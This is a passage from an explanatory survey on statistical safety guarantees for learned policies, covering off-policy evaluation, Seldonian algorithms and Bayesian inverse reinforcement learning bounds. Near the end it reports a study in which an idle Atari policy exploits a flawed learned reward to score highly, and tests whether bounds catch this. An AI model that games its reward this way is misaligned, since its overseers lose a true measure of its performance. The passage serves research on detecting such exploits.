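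A search for failures can also help estimate how often they happen. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) selects situations in which a policy is likely to fail while keeping the estimated failure probability unbiased. It can find these situations by reusing data from the policy's training, when failures are more common. On a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, the method took minutes to hours instead of days. The stress test's 94.6% is harder to convert into a crash rate because the adversary may never try some kinds of error that would cause a crash, and reweighting the crashes it does find can't account for the missing ones.

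### Errors in the simulator

All these methods estimate how often the car crashes in the simulator. If simulated drivers cut in on one merge in 10,000 but real drivers do so on three, the merging car's real crash rate is three times the estimate. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate models of other road users can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The behaviors that matter most are rare in recordings of real traffic, so their frequencies are the hardest to estimate accurately.

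Vincent and colleagues must assume that the simulator exactly matches reality to apply bounds from simulated runs to a real robot. They also show how to make the bounds more cautious if the user specifies how large the mismatch might be. For crashes, even a tiny mismatch can matter more than the simulated rate. Suppose a simulator shows one crash in 10 million trips, and its outcomes differ from real ones on no more than one trip in 10,000. The real crash rate could then be just over one in 10,000, about a thousand times the simulated rate.

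Developers can correct a simulator by running the same situations in reality, as researchers have done with robot arms. This works for robot arms because they fail often enough for the comparison to reveal errors. If a car completed a thousand merges without a crash both in reality and in simulation, the results would barely help developers tell whether the true crash rate is one in 100,000 or one in 10,000. Real tests can check the parts of a simulator that are easy to observe, such as braking distances and how often drivers change lanes, but developers largely have to assume that those parts combine correctly in a crash.

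### Near-misses

Near-misses are more common than crashes, so a fleet can count them over far fewer real miles. A common measure is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Warner and colleagues counted any run in which this fell below 1.5 seconds. Their second search method produced 19 such runs out of 300, and nine of those 19 ended in a collision. They calculated that avoiding four of the collisions would have required harder braking than the truck was capable of, and they blamed the other five on the driving software.

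That ratio of nine collisions to 19 close calls came from a deliberate search for dangerous situations, so it can't predict how many close calls on a real road will end in a crash. Estimating a crash rate from near-misses requires knowing how many crashes to expect per near-miss, and that number may differ between cars. A policy that brakes late but reliably could have many near-misses and few crashes, while one that can't detect pedestrians in dark clothing may drive normally until it hits one.

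Measures of danger can be wrong. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods for predicting an imminent dangerous event tend either to raise too many alarms or to miss real dangers. False alarms waste simulation time, but missed dangers are worse for a method like dense reinforcement learning, which makes hostile moves more common only at moments its danger measure has flagged. At any other moment, a dangerous event remains as rare as in ordinary traffic, so testers may easily miss it.

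## How can an algorithm return only policies that pass a safety test?

A company that wants to update its cars' driving policy usually has a large record of trips driven by the old one. Off-policy evaluation uses this record to estimate how a new policy would perform before anyone rides with it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, added a lower confidence bound to the estimate. Later that year, they used the bound as the final test in an algorithm that searches for better policies and returns one only if it passes.

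### Reweighting recorded trips

Like rare-event simulation, the method uses importance sampling, but its weights correct for a change in the car's choices instead of the traffic's. Suppose that at one point in every merge, the car either accelerates or brakes. The old policy accelerates with a probability of 20%, and the new one with a probability of 60%. A merge returns 14 if the car accelerates and 8 if it brakes, so the old policy's expected return is 9.2.

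To evaluate the new policy without letting it drive, the developers multiply the return of each recorded merge by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then average the results. This ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for accelerating and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for braking. If the car accelerated in 200 of 1,000 recorded merges and braked in the rest, the estimate is (200 × 3 × 14 + 800 × 0.5 × 8) / 1,000 = 11.6, which equals the new policy's expected return.

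A real merge involves many decisions. A trajectory is the record of one rollout, with its states, actions and rewards, and its weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/β(a_T|s_T)

Here π is the new policy, β is the old one, and π(a|s) is the probability that π takes action a in state s. The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how other drivers react, but they react to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The probabilities of their reactions therefore cancel, and the developers don't need a model of the traffic. The average of w times the return over all the recorded trajectories is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return.

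The record can support this only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. If the old policy never accelerated into a short gap, the record contains no evidence about what happens when a car does. Thomas and colleagues rescale the returns so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1. Trajectories that the old policy could never produce then add nothing to the estimate, as if they had all returned 0. This may make the estimate too low, but a lower bound computed from it is still valid. The method also assumes that traffic still behaves as it did when the company recorded the trips.

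### Capping the largest weights

Weighted returns can be very large, which makes them hard to bound. Thomas and colleagues show this with mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They recorded 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible value was more than a billion. The table gives the 95% lower bounds they computed from these trajectories.

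| Inequality | What limits its precision | Lower bound on expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Sample variance, and largest possible value divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest value in the sample | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues | Sample variance, and a cap chosen by the user | 0.154 |

The first two bounds are useless, because everyone already knows that the expected return is at least 0. The new inequality replaces every weighted return above a cap c with c itself. This can only lower the true average, so a lower bound on the average of the capped values is also a lower bound on the expected return. If Ȳ is the sample average of the capped values and s² is their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

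ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

A high cap makes the last term large, while a low cap lowers the average too much. The best cap in the mountain car example was around 100, which makes the last term less than 0.01. The user must fix the cap c without looking at the data used for the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest.

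They also tested the method on digital advertising. They used data from a Fortune 50 company's website to build a simulator in which a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. After 2 million simulated visitors, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the old policy's average. After 5 million, it was 0.0803. The company's site has several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect that much data within weeks.

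### Search on one part, test on the other

The developers can't use a bound on one new policy to decide which policy to try. If they computed bounds for thousands of policies on the same data and picked the policy with the best bound, they would run into the problem of repeated testing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, avoids this by keeping most of the data for a single test.

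Suppose the developers have 5,000 recorded merges, a performance floor of 11 and a permitted error δ of 5%. The algorithm puts a fifth of the merges, 1,000, into a training set and keeps the other 4,000 for the test. For every policy it considers, it uses the training set to estimate the expected return and to predict the lower bound that the 4,000 test merges would give. Among the policies whose predicted bound meets the floor, it chooses the one with the highest estimated return as its candidate. For example, it would choose a policy with an estimate of 11.6 and a predicted bound of 11.2 over one with an estimate of 11.9 and a predicted bound of 10.8, because 10.8 is below the floor. If no policy is predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

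The algorithm then computes the candidate's actual lower bound from the 4,000 test merges. If the bound is at least 11, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the company keeps the old policy. Because the search never used the test merges, a candidate whose true expected return is below 11 has at most a 5% chance of passing.

With little data, the search tends to pick a policy that happens to look excellent on the training set and then fails the test. To prevent this, the algorithm can restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy π₀ and a new one:

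mixed policy = α × π + (1 − α) × π₀

If the old policy accelerates 40% of the time in some state and α is 0.5, the mixed policy must accelerate between 20% and 70% of the time there. A small α makes the candidate more likely to pass, partly because the weights stay closer to 1, but limits how much the policy can improve. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly searching on one part of the training set and checking the result on another.

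### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on mountain car, on a grid of 16 squares that an agent had to cross from corner to corner, and on a new version of the advertising problem with data from a Fortune 20 company. They set the floor to the estimated performance of the old policy and δ to 5%.

On mountain car, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories and used the capped inequality. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it searched only mixtures, and it found an optimal policy with 5,000. Conservative policy iteration, an older method also meant to guarantee steady improvement, needs so much data that it would never have changed the policy in the grid experiment.

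The team also ran the algorithm repeatedly, using each approved policy to collect more data. This worked better than running it once on all the data. With 200 mountain car trajectories and approximate bounds, repeated runs reached an average return of 0.7 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single run. As the policy improves, it produces more trajectories like those of even better policies, so the bounds on those better policies become tighter.

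The algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car and never on the other two problems, although the advertising result comes from only ten runs. These low error rates are encouraging, but the proof does not cover all of them. The version that the team ran adds new trajectories to the old test set instead of starting a fresh one, so earlier test results influence which candidates it later tests on the same data. The strict guarantee therefore holds only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they expect the effect to be small compared with how conservative the capped inequality is.

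### A hundred decisions in a row

Robots make many decisions per second. At 20 decisions a second, a six-second merge has 120 of them, and the weight of a trajectory is the product of 120 ratios. Even small differences between two policies can produce a huge product. If every ratio is 1.1, then after 100 steps the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With returns between 0 and 1, 10,000 trajectories and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is

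13,800 × √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 169

The true value lies between 0 and 1, so this bound is worthless. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 28 billion trajectories.

Hoeffding's inequality makes this case look worse than it is, because a trajectory with a weight of 13,800 would almost never occur. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The ratios are then 1.1 and 0.9, and most trajectories contain a similar number of each. So the average squared weight, which largely determines how noisy the estimate is, is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. With the same 10,000 trajectories, the capped inequality typically has a margin of less than 0.07.

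A better inequality does not help when the policies differ substantially. If the new policy chooses the two actions 90% and 10% of the time, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and the average squared weight after 100 steps is about 3 × 10²¹. A typical recorded trajectory, with 50 actions of each kind, has a weight of less than 10⁻²². The estimate depends mainly on trajectories in which the old policy happened to choose the favored action about 90 times out of 100, and 10,000 trajectories will almost certainly include none. The estimate will therefore be close to zero however good the new policy is, and the algorithm will find no solution.

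The problem is worse for precise robots. Suppose the old policy's steering angle varies randomly around its target with a standard deviation of one degree, and the new policy aims half a degree farther left at every step. After 100 steps, the average squared weight is e²⁵, or about 72 billion. If the standard deviation is a tenth of a degree, the average is that large after a single step. Data from a policy with no randomness give no information about any action except the one it always takes.

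Chandak and colleagues list this exponential growth as a limitation of their method and say it may be unavoidable unless the problem is Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A robot whose cameras cannot see around a parked van does not observe the full state, so it may not be able to use methods that rely on this property.

### Cheaper estimates

Some methods reduce the noise by changing the weights. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later actions can't have affected it, and the estimate stays unbiased. However, the merging car gets most of its reward at the end, when it either completes the merge or crashes, so most of its reward is still weighted by nearly the full product of ratios.

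Weighted importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted returns by the total weight instead of the number of trajectories. This usually makes the estimate much less noisy but also biases it. Thomas and colleagues use it to choose the candidate policy, where bias can at worst lead to a poor choice, but not in the exact safety test, because the guarantee depends on that test.

The bootstrap replaces the inequality with repeated sampling. A computer draws n values at random from the n weighted returns, allowing repeats, and averages them. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the spread of the averages indicates how far the original estimate may be from the true value. The lower bound is roughly the value that 5% of the averages fall below, with a correction for skewed data. In the mountain car and advertising experiments, this method needed less data than the capped inequality, and in some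 cases 50 trajectories were enough to approve an improved policy.

Thomas and colleagues call the bootstrap semi-safe because its error rate can exceed δ, and they defend it by noting that it is common in medical research. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on random numbers with a long upper tail like that of weighted returns. Across a million trials, its error rate stayed slightly above the permitted 5%, while the capped inequality made no errors. The bootstrap has a more serious weakness when crashes are rare, because if the record contains no crash, none of the 2,000 resamples will contain one.

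Developers can also use the record to learn a model of how traffic responds to the car, then run the new policy in that model. This avoids multiplying ratios, so long trips are less of a problem. But errors in the model affect the result, as errors in a simulator do, and Chandak and colleagues note that statistical guarantees for such methods typically require strong assumptions about the model's form.

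### Copying the old policy where data are thin

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, uses a learned model but limits where the new policy may rely on it. Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes published the method in 2019. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each state in the recorded data. If an action's count in a state is below a threshold, the new policy must give it the same probability in that state as the old policy did. The algorithm can change the other probabilities to raise the expected return in the model.

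Suppose the threshold is 50. In wide gaps, the record contains thousands of examples of both accelerating and braking, so the new policy can choose whichever works better. In very short gaps, the old policy accelerated 5% of the time, and the record contains only 12 examples of it. The new policy must keep accelerating exactly 5% of the time in those gaps, even if all 12 attempts went well. An ordinary algorithm might learn from the same 12 examples to accelerate every time.

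The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most a certain margin, which shrinks as the threshold rises. A higher threshold also leaves the new policy less room to improve. The proof applies to problems with a finite number of states. A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so the robot needs some way to count similar situations together, and it is hard to decide which are similar enough.

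SPIBB also keeps the old policy's behavior in situations that are rare in the record, which include most of the dangerous ones. If the old policy brakes too late for cyclists at night and the record contains few such encounters, the new policy will brake too late as well. A company whose old policy is already good may accept this, but SPIBB does not make a bad policy safe.

### Letting the user write the constraint

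In all these methods, a bad policy is one with a low expected return. Thomas and colleagues broadened this definition in 2019 by letting users decide what counts as undesirable. They call algorithms that allow this Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The designer of a Seldonian algorithm tries to do as well as possible on the main objective while meeting the condition Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for every limit the user sets, each with its own g and δ. A taxi company could set separate minimum standards of the kind Koopman recommends, such as one for crashes with pedestrians and another for crashes with other cars.

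In the version for reinforcement learning, the user only has to recognize undesirable behavior in a record, for example by marking each trip on which another driver had to brake hard. The user does not need to know how any particular policy would behave, because the algorithm estimates how often this would happen under a new policy and compares that estimate with the rate under the old one.

The researchers tested their insulin example on a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The policy set the dose before each meal, and each recorded history covered one day. They compared a Seldonian algorithm with a standard one that used importance sampling to pick the policy with the highest estimated return. The standard algorithm's reward function penalized low blood sugar, but the algorithm still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, because it relied on estimates that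 were too optimistic. The Seldonian algorithm never did this in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

If the trials are independent, 200 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the chance of a harmful change is below 1.5%. The paper's supplement calls the algorithm quasi-Seldonian because its safety test relies on an approximation, as semi-safe methods do. The problem was also easier than driving. Each history contains few decisions, because people eat only a few meals a day, and low blood sugar is common enough to measure within months.

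Crashes are much rarer. Suppose the taxi company wants a new policy that crashes on at most one trip in 1,000, and it has 5,000 recorded trips. Even if none of them contains a crash, the last term of the capped inequality alone is at least 0.17 percentage points, which exceeds the company's 0.1% limit. The algorithm would almost always return "no solution found". Users can set any constraint, but the algorithm needs enough data to test it.

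Returning "no solution found" does not make the old policy safe. The framework never counts this answer as an error, which is reasonable if a doctor can continue a treatment that works. A company that has never put a self-driving car on the road has no such fallback, except to leave the driving to people. Thomas and colleagues also say that the framework does not address undesirable behavior that the user never considered.

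Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, including Niekum and Thomas, applied the framework to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). They trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. Their algorithm makes a language model more helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average harm score below a limit, then tests the result on prompts it had set aside. It can run the new model on these prompts without risk, so it needs no importance weights. In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials do not show whether the test would have stopped a bad one. The guarantee covers only the average of a learned harm score, and it depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts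 as those in the test.

### Bounding the worst trips

A company may want to limit the average over its worst trips as well as the average over all trips. Weighted returns are not suitable for this, because multiplying a return of 100 by a weight of 3 gives 300, which is not the return of any trip. Chandak and colleagues instead apply the weights to the count of trips. If Gᵢ is the return of recorded trip i and wᵢ is its weight, their estimate of the share of the new policy's trips that would return x or less is

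F̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1[Gᵢ ≤ x]

where 1[Gᵢ ≤ x] is 1 if the trip returned x or less and 0 otherwise. Suppose that five of 10,000 recorded trips ended in a crash, and each of the five has a weight of 3 because the new policy is more likely to take the actions that led to it. The estimated crash rate of the new policy is 5 × 3 / 10,000, or 0.15%, compared with 0.05% in the record.

The method computes upper and lower bounds on the true share of trips that return x or less at several values of x, dividing the permitted error among them. This share cannot fall as x rises, so the bounds enclose the whole curve. The worst curve that fits between them gives lower bounds on the expected return, the return at any VaR level and the average return over the worst 1% of trips. All of these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

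Chandak and colleagues tested this on a diabetes simulator, a simulated recommendation system and a grid problem. Their bounds on the mean were competitive with those from the capped inequality, which is designed for the mean alone. Bounds on CVaR needed more data than bounds on the median. The taxi company needed about 15,000 trips driven by policy A to say anything useful about the worst 1%, and would usually need more if it had to reweight trips driven by another policy.

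The method also requires the probability that the old policy gave to each action it took. A company can store these probabilities while its own policy is driving. A recording of a human driver shows only what the driver did, so the developers would have to estimate the probability of each action, and any error in the estimate would affect the weights.

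## What can a robot guarantee when it has only seen demonstrations?

A company that reweights recorded trips knows the return of each one because it wrote the reward. A robot that learns from a person has only a record of what the demonstrator did, and many rewards would explain the same record. A driver who lets a short gap go by may be afraid of a crash, or she may only want to avoid making the driver behind brake. A policy that squeezes into short gaps whenever the road behind is empty would suit her if she was only being considerate, but not if she was afraid of a crash.

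Researchers therefore try to bound the policy loss, which is the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the robot's policy, both measured by the demonstrator's reward. They must do this without knowing that reward.

### Bounds that hold for every reward

Most of this work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable facts about a situation. For a merge, the features might be the seconds spent on the slip road and the number of times a driver behind has to brake hard. The developers choose the features but don't know the weights. A policy's feature counts, written μ(π), are the average totals of each feature under policy π. If w is the vector of weights, the expected return is w · μ(π), the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

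In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng avoided having to work out what the demonstrator wants by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features. A policy with the same feature counts as the demonstrator then has the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If the counts differ slightly and the total size of the weights is limited, the returns also differ only slightly. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) derives a tighter bound to compare with its own method. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 and the demonstrator acts optimally, the policy loss is at most the largest difference in any single feature count.

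Suppose the driver averages 8 seconds on the slip road and 0.1 hard brakings per merge, while the robot averages 6 seconds and 0.4 hard brakings. The bound is the largest difference, which is 2. The robot would do that much worse than the driver only if the driver's reward gave braking no weight and increased with every extra second on the slip road. A driver with that reward would never have merged. The bound still allows for it because it is calculated only from averages, not from what the driver chose to do at each moment.

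Measuring the driver's feature counts also takes many demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng, and later Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, used inequalities like Hoeffding's to calculate how many are needed.

### Bounds over likely rewards

Brown and Niekum's method uses the demonstrator's choices to work out which rewards are plausible. It builds on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. For a possible reward R, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. The method assumes that a demonstrator is more likely to choose actions with a higher Q:

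P(a | s, R) = exp(c × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c × Q(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b

The number c expresses how much the developers trust the demonstrator. At c = 0 she acts at random, and when c is large she almost always picks the best action. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded choices gives the probability of the whole demonstration under reward R. Bayes' rule then combines this probability with a prior over rewards to give a posterior.

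For example, suppose a patient reward and a hurried reward are equally likely at first. Under the patient reward, braking at a short gap is worth 10 and accelerating is worth 9. Under the hurried reward, braking is worth 9.5 and accelerating is worth 10. With c = 1, a patient driver brakes 73% of the time and a hurried driver 38%, so seeing the driver brake once raises the probability of the patient reward from 50% to 66%. With c = 10, the same observation raises it to 99.3%.

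There are too many possible weights to check them all, so a computer draws a sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with random weights, proposes a small change, finds the best policy under the new weights and calculates how probable the demonstrations are under them. It accepts every change that makes the weights more probable and some of those that don't. Over a long run, it visits each region of weights about in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

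For every sampled reward, the computer then calculates the robot's policy loss and sorts the results from smallest to largest. With N = 1,000 samples, the 950th loss is an estimate of the 95% value at risk (VaR), the loss that the policy stays at or below under 95% of the likely rewards. But a sample can contain too many mild rewards by luck, and the 950th loss would be too low about half the time. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of being below the true VaR, so the number below it averages 950 and typically varies by about √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 6.9. To be wrong at most a share δ of the time, Brown and Niekum take the loss with rank

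k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. This gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss.

### From 23,146 demonstrations to one

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds, each with 81 squares and eight kinds of terrain. The robot had to infer the penalty for each kind. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The bound on the 95% VaR averaged 0.94 after one demonstration of 100 steps and 0.13 after nine demonstrations. The bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98% of cases.

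Syed and Schapire's older bound on a policy's loss was 142.59 after one demonstration and 47.53 after nine. Both values are uninformative because no policy in these worlds could lose more than 10. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring this bound down to 0.94.

The older bound holds for every possible set of weights, while the newer one holds only if the prior and the assumed model of the demonstrator are right. Both were right in this test, because the researchers drew the true weights evenly from the same range that the prior treated as equally likely, and the demonstrations were optimal. A real driver's priorities come from no known distribution, so the 98% figure is a best case.

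A second test used a simulated three-lane highway, where the robot's car was faster than the traffic. The robot saw one demonstration of 100 choices, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. The researchers then bounded the loss of three hand-built policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from feature counts | Bound on the 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
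| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Judged by feature counts, the policy that tries to hit cars looks better than the one that never hits them. The safe policy keeps to the right while the demonstrator used every lane, so their lane counts differ a lot. Collisions take up fewer moments than lane use, so they affect the counts less. The VaR bound ranks all three policies correctly because a driver would be very unlikely to steer around car after car if collisions didn't matter to her. The sizes of the bounds are less reassuring, since a developer who saw only 0.85 and 1.09 would hardly guess that one policy never crashes and the other crashes constantly.

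### What the 95% refers to

The worst 5% in this bound are the sampled rewards under which the policy does worst, not the worst 5% of trips. The method computes an expected return under each sampled reward, which averages over the outcomes of individual trips. Of the taxi company's two available policies, A has the higher expected return under the company's reward. If the demonstrations left no doubt that the passengers shared that reward, every sampled reward would be the same, and A would be the best available policy under all of them. Its bound would then be zero at any level of α, even though it crashes once in 1,000 trips.

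Policy loss also doesn't measure how good the best policy is. If the slip road is so short that even the best policy often crashes, a robot that matches that policy has a low loss but is still dangerous. The same can happen if the demonstrator drives recklessly on purpose, because the loss is measured using her reward.

In this method, δ covers only the error from drawing a finite number of rewards, whereas in the tests on recorded trips it was the permitted chance of getting misleading data. Drawing 100,000 samples instead of 1,000 moves the rank from the top 4% of losses to within about a tenth of a percentage point of the exact 95% mark. The company can get that precision with more computing time, without recording another merge. The confidence level is now set by α, so if the model is right, the true loss has a 95% probability of being no higher than the 95% VaR.

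The model of the demonstrator may well be wrong. In another grid-world test, Brown and Niekum had the demonstrator choose at random 20% of the time. With the trust parameter c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were still highly accurate. With c = 50, which is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations, the bounds often fell below the true loss because the method treated the demonstrator's slips as deliberate choices. Brown and Niekum left tuning c to future work. More samples make the bound more precise but don't correct the error from a badly chosen c, so developers still need to tune c for their own demonstrator.

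### Asking for help

A robot with a high bound on its policy loss can ask for another demonstration, and the same calculation can suggest which state to ask about. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) compute the VaR of the policy loss separately for each possible starting state. The robot asks what to do in the state with the highest VaR, adds the answer to its data and recalculates, repeating this until the highest VaR falls below a threshold.

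Many earlier methods have the robot ask for help where it is most uncertain, which can waste questions. In one small grid world, the robot didn't know the penalty for crossing blue squares, but from the right-hand side it had to cross one anyway. Using a method based on uncertainty about the best action, the robot asked about that area twice. Using the risk-aware method, it asked once and moved on to a place where a wrong choice could lead to a large loss. In a test on a grid with a barrier, where the robot could start from any square, choosing questions at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as the risk-aware method to bring the worst loss close to zero.

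The robot can also show the person a short run of its own and ask which parts were good. The risk-aware method takes a hundredth of a second to choose a run. An older method that chose runs to gain the most information learned more from each question, but it took 866 seconds to choose a run, which is longer than most people would wait.

The most practical test was table setting. A single demonstration of a vase in the center of a table could mean that the vase belongs in the center, anywhere on the table, or next to a particular cup. The robot generated 50 arrangements of the other objects, found the one where its placement of the vase was riskiest, and asked where the vase should go. The loss here is a distance, so a user can set a meaningful threshold, such as five centimeters. On average over 100 trials, the bound stayed above the largest placement error and moved closer to it with each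 answer. A program with a known preference gave the answers in these trials. Brown and colleagues then tried the learned preferences on a real robot.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

Distances are easy to interpret, but most rewards have no natural unit. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the loss on a common scale:

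normalized loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Each V is an expected return, and the random policy picks its actions at random, regardless of the state. A loss of 0 means the robot performs as well as possible, and a loss of 1 means it does no better than the random policy. The robot reports that it has enough demonstrations when its bound on the 95% VaR of this loss falls below the user's chosen threshold.

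The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and steering around lava. One stops when the learned policy stops changing. It was often wrong, since a policy may stop changing only because the last few demonstrations were alike. The other checks the policy against demonstrations set aside for testing. It was about as accurate as the new rule but needed more demonstrations. To reach a normalized loss of 0.1 in the grid worlds, Abbeel and Ng's bound would have required 1.6 million demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's would have required 3.7 million.

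Trinh and colleagues also let 11 people teach the robot in two of the simulations. Their demonstrations were wrong 14% of the time in the grid world and 8% in the driving task. The robot stopped after seeing what to do in about a quarter of the states, compared with 45% to 69% under the other stopping rules. The participants rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate simulated test, the rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were bad.

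The threshold needs more care than these results suggest. Normalized loss is measured relative to a random policy, so on tasks where acting at random is catastrophic, even an unsafe policy can have a low normalized loss. Suppose the best policy for the merging car has an expected return of 12, and a random one crashes in half of its merges, for an expected return of about −500. A normalized loss of 0.1 then permits an expected return of −39. If a crash has a return of −1,005, a policy that crashes in one merge out of 20 would pass. The user study used an even looser threshold of 0.3.

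Trinh and colleagues offer an alternative for robots that already have a safe policy. The robot stops when a lower bound on its percentage improvement over that policy is high enough. This criterion avoids the comparison with random driving and is closer to the tests that compare a new driving policy with the old one. The percentage makes sense only if the old policy's return is positive, because dividing by a negative return makes an improvement look like a decline.

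If its prior and its model of the demonstrator are right, a robot can check its bound after every demonstration and stop at the first pass without invalidating the bound, even though it is testing until something passes. This works because the posterior depends on the demonstrations, not on when the robot planned to stop. If the prior or the model is wrong, the robot loses this protection along with its other guarantees.

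### Learning from ranked attempts

All these methods have to find the best policy for every reward they sample. That takes a moment in a grid world and hours when the robot sees through a camera. Bayesian REX, the main product of the Texas project, avoids this step. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, give the algorithm several attempts at a task, some better than others, and tell it which of each pair is better. If attempts i and j have total rewards R(i) and R(j), the model assumes that

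P(j ranks above i) = exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

where β expresses trust in the rankings. Nothing in this formula requires the best policy. A neural network first learns to summarize each camera image as 64 numbers, which serve as the features. The computer adds these up once for each attempt, and checking a new set of weights then takes only a few multiplications. With 12 attempts, and so 66 pairs, it drew 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. The standard method needed more than ten hours on a powerful graphics processor for one.

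The team tested the algorithm on five Atari video games without giving it the score. Policies trained on the learned rewards beat the best of the 12 attempts in every game. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, they scored more than 5,500 points, against 1,332 for the best attempt. A policy can outperform every attempt because the algorithm learns from the rankings what makes one attempt better than another, and the policy can then do more of it. The researchers ranked the attempts by their true scores, so the rankings contained no errors.

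To bound a policy's performance, the team ran it 100 times, averaged its features and calculated its expected return under each sampled reward. They reported the fifth percentile as a 95% lower bound, without correcting for the finite sample. They then tried to fool the method with a policy that does nothing. In some games, such a policy survives until the emulator shuts down, and the learned rewards tend to favor long games. The table compares the do-nothing policy with an ordinary, partly trained one. The predicted returns are in units of the learned reward, not game points.

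| Game | Policy | True score | Predicted average return | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In Beam Rider and Breakout, a policy that does nothing has a better average than one that plays, but a worse lower bound. This is the paper's best evidence that looking at the worst likely rewards can catch a policy that exploits a flaw in the learned reward. In Seaquest, the bound fails because the idle policy scores more than 30 times as high on it as the policy that plays. Too few of the sampled rewards penalized idleness, so the fifth percentile was as misleading as the average.

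Adding one ranked example of doing nothing lowered the policy's bound in Seaquest from 842.5 to −578.2. Brown and colleagues take this as an argument for keeping a person involved, and the fix takes little work. But they knew what to add because they had designed the trick and could see the true score, while a developer who saw only the bound would have had no reason to look for a problem.

The bound can also be far too low. In Breakout, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 401 points, about ten times as many as the partly trained one, but its lower bound was −370.2. The best attempt in the data had scored only 32, so the sampled rewards assigned different values to hitting the upper rows of bricks. After the team added one ranked run of this policy and one run of doing nothing, the policy's bound rose to 289.1. So a low bound may mean only that the data contains nothing like the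 policy.

### Missing features

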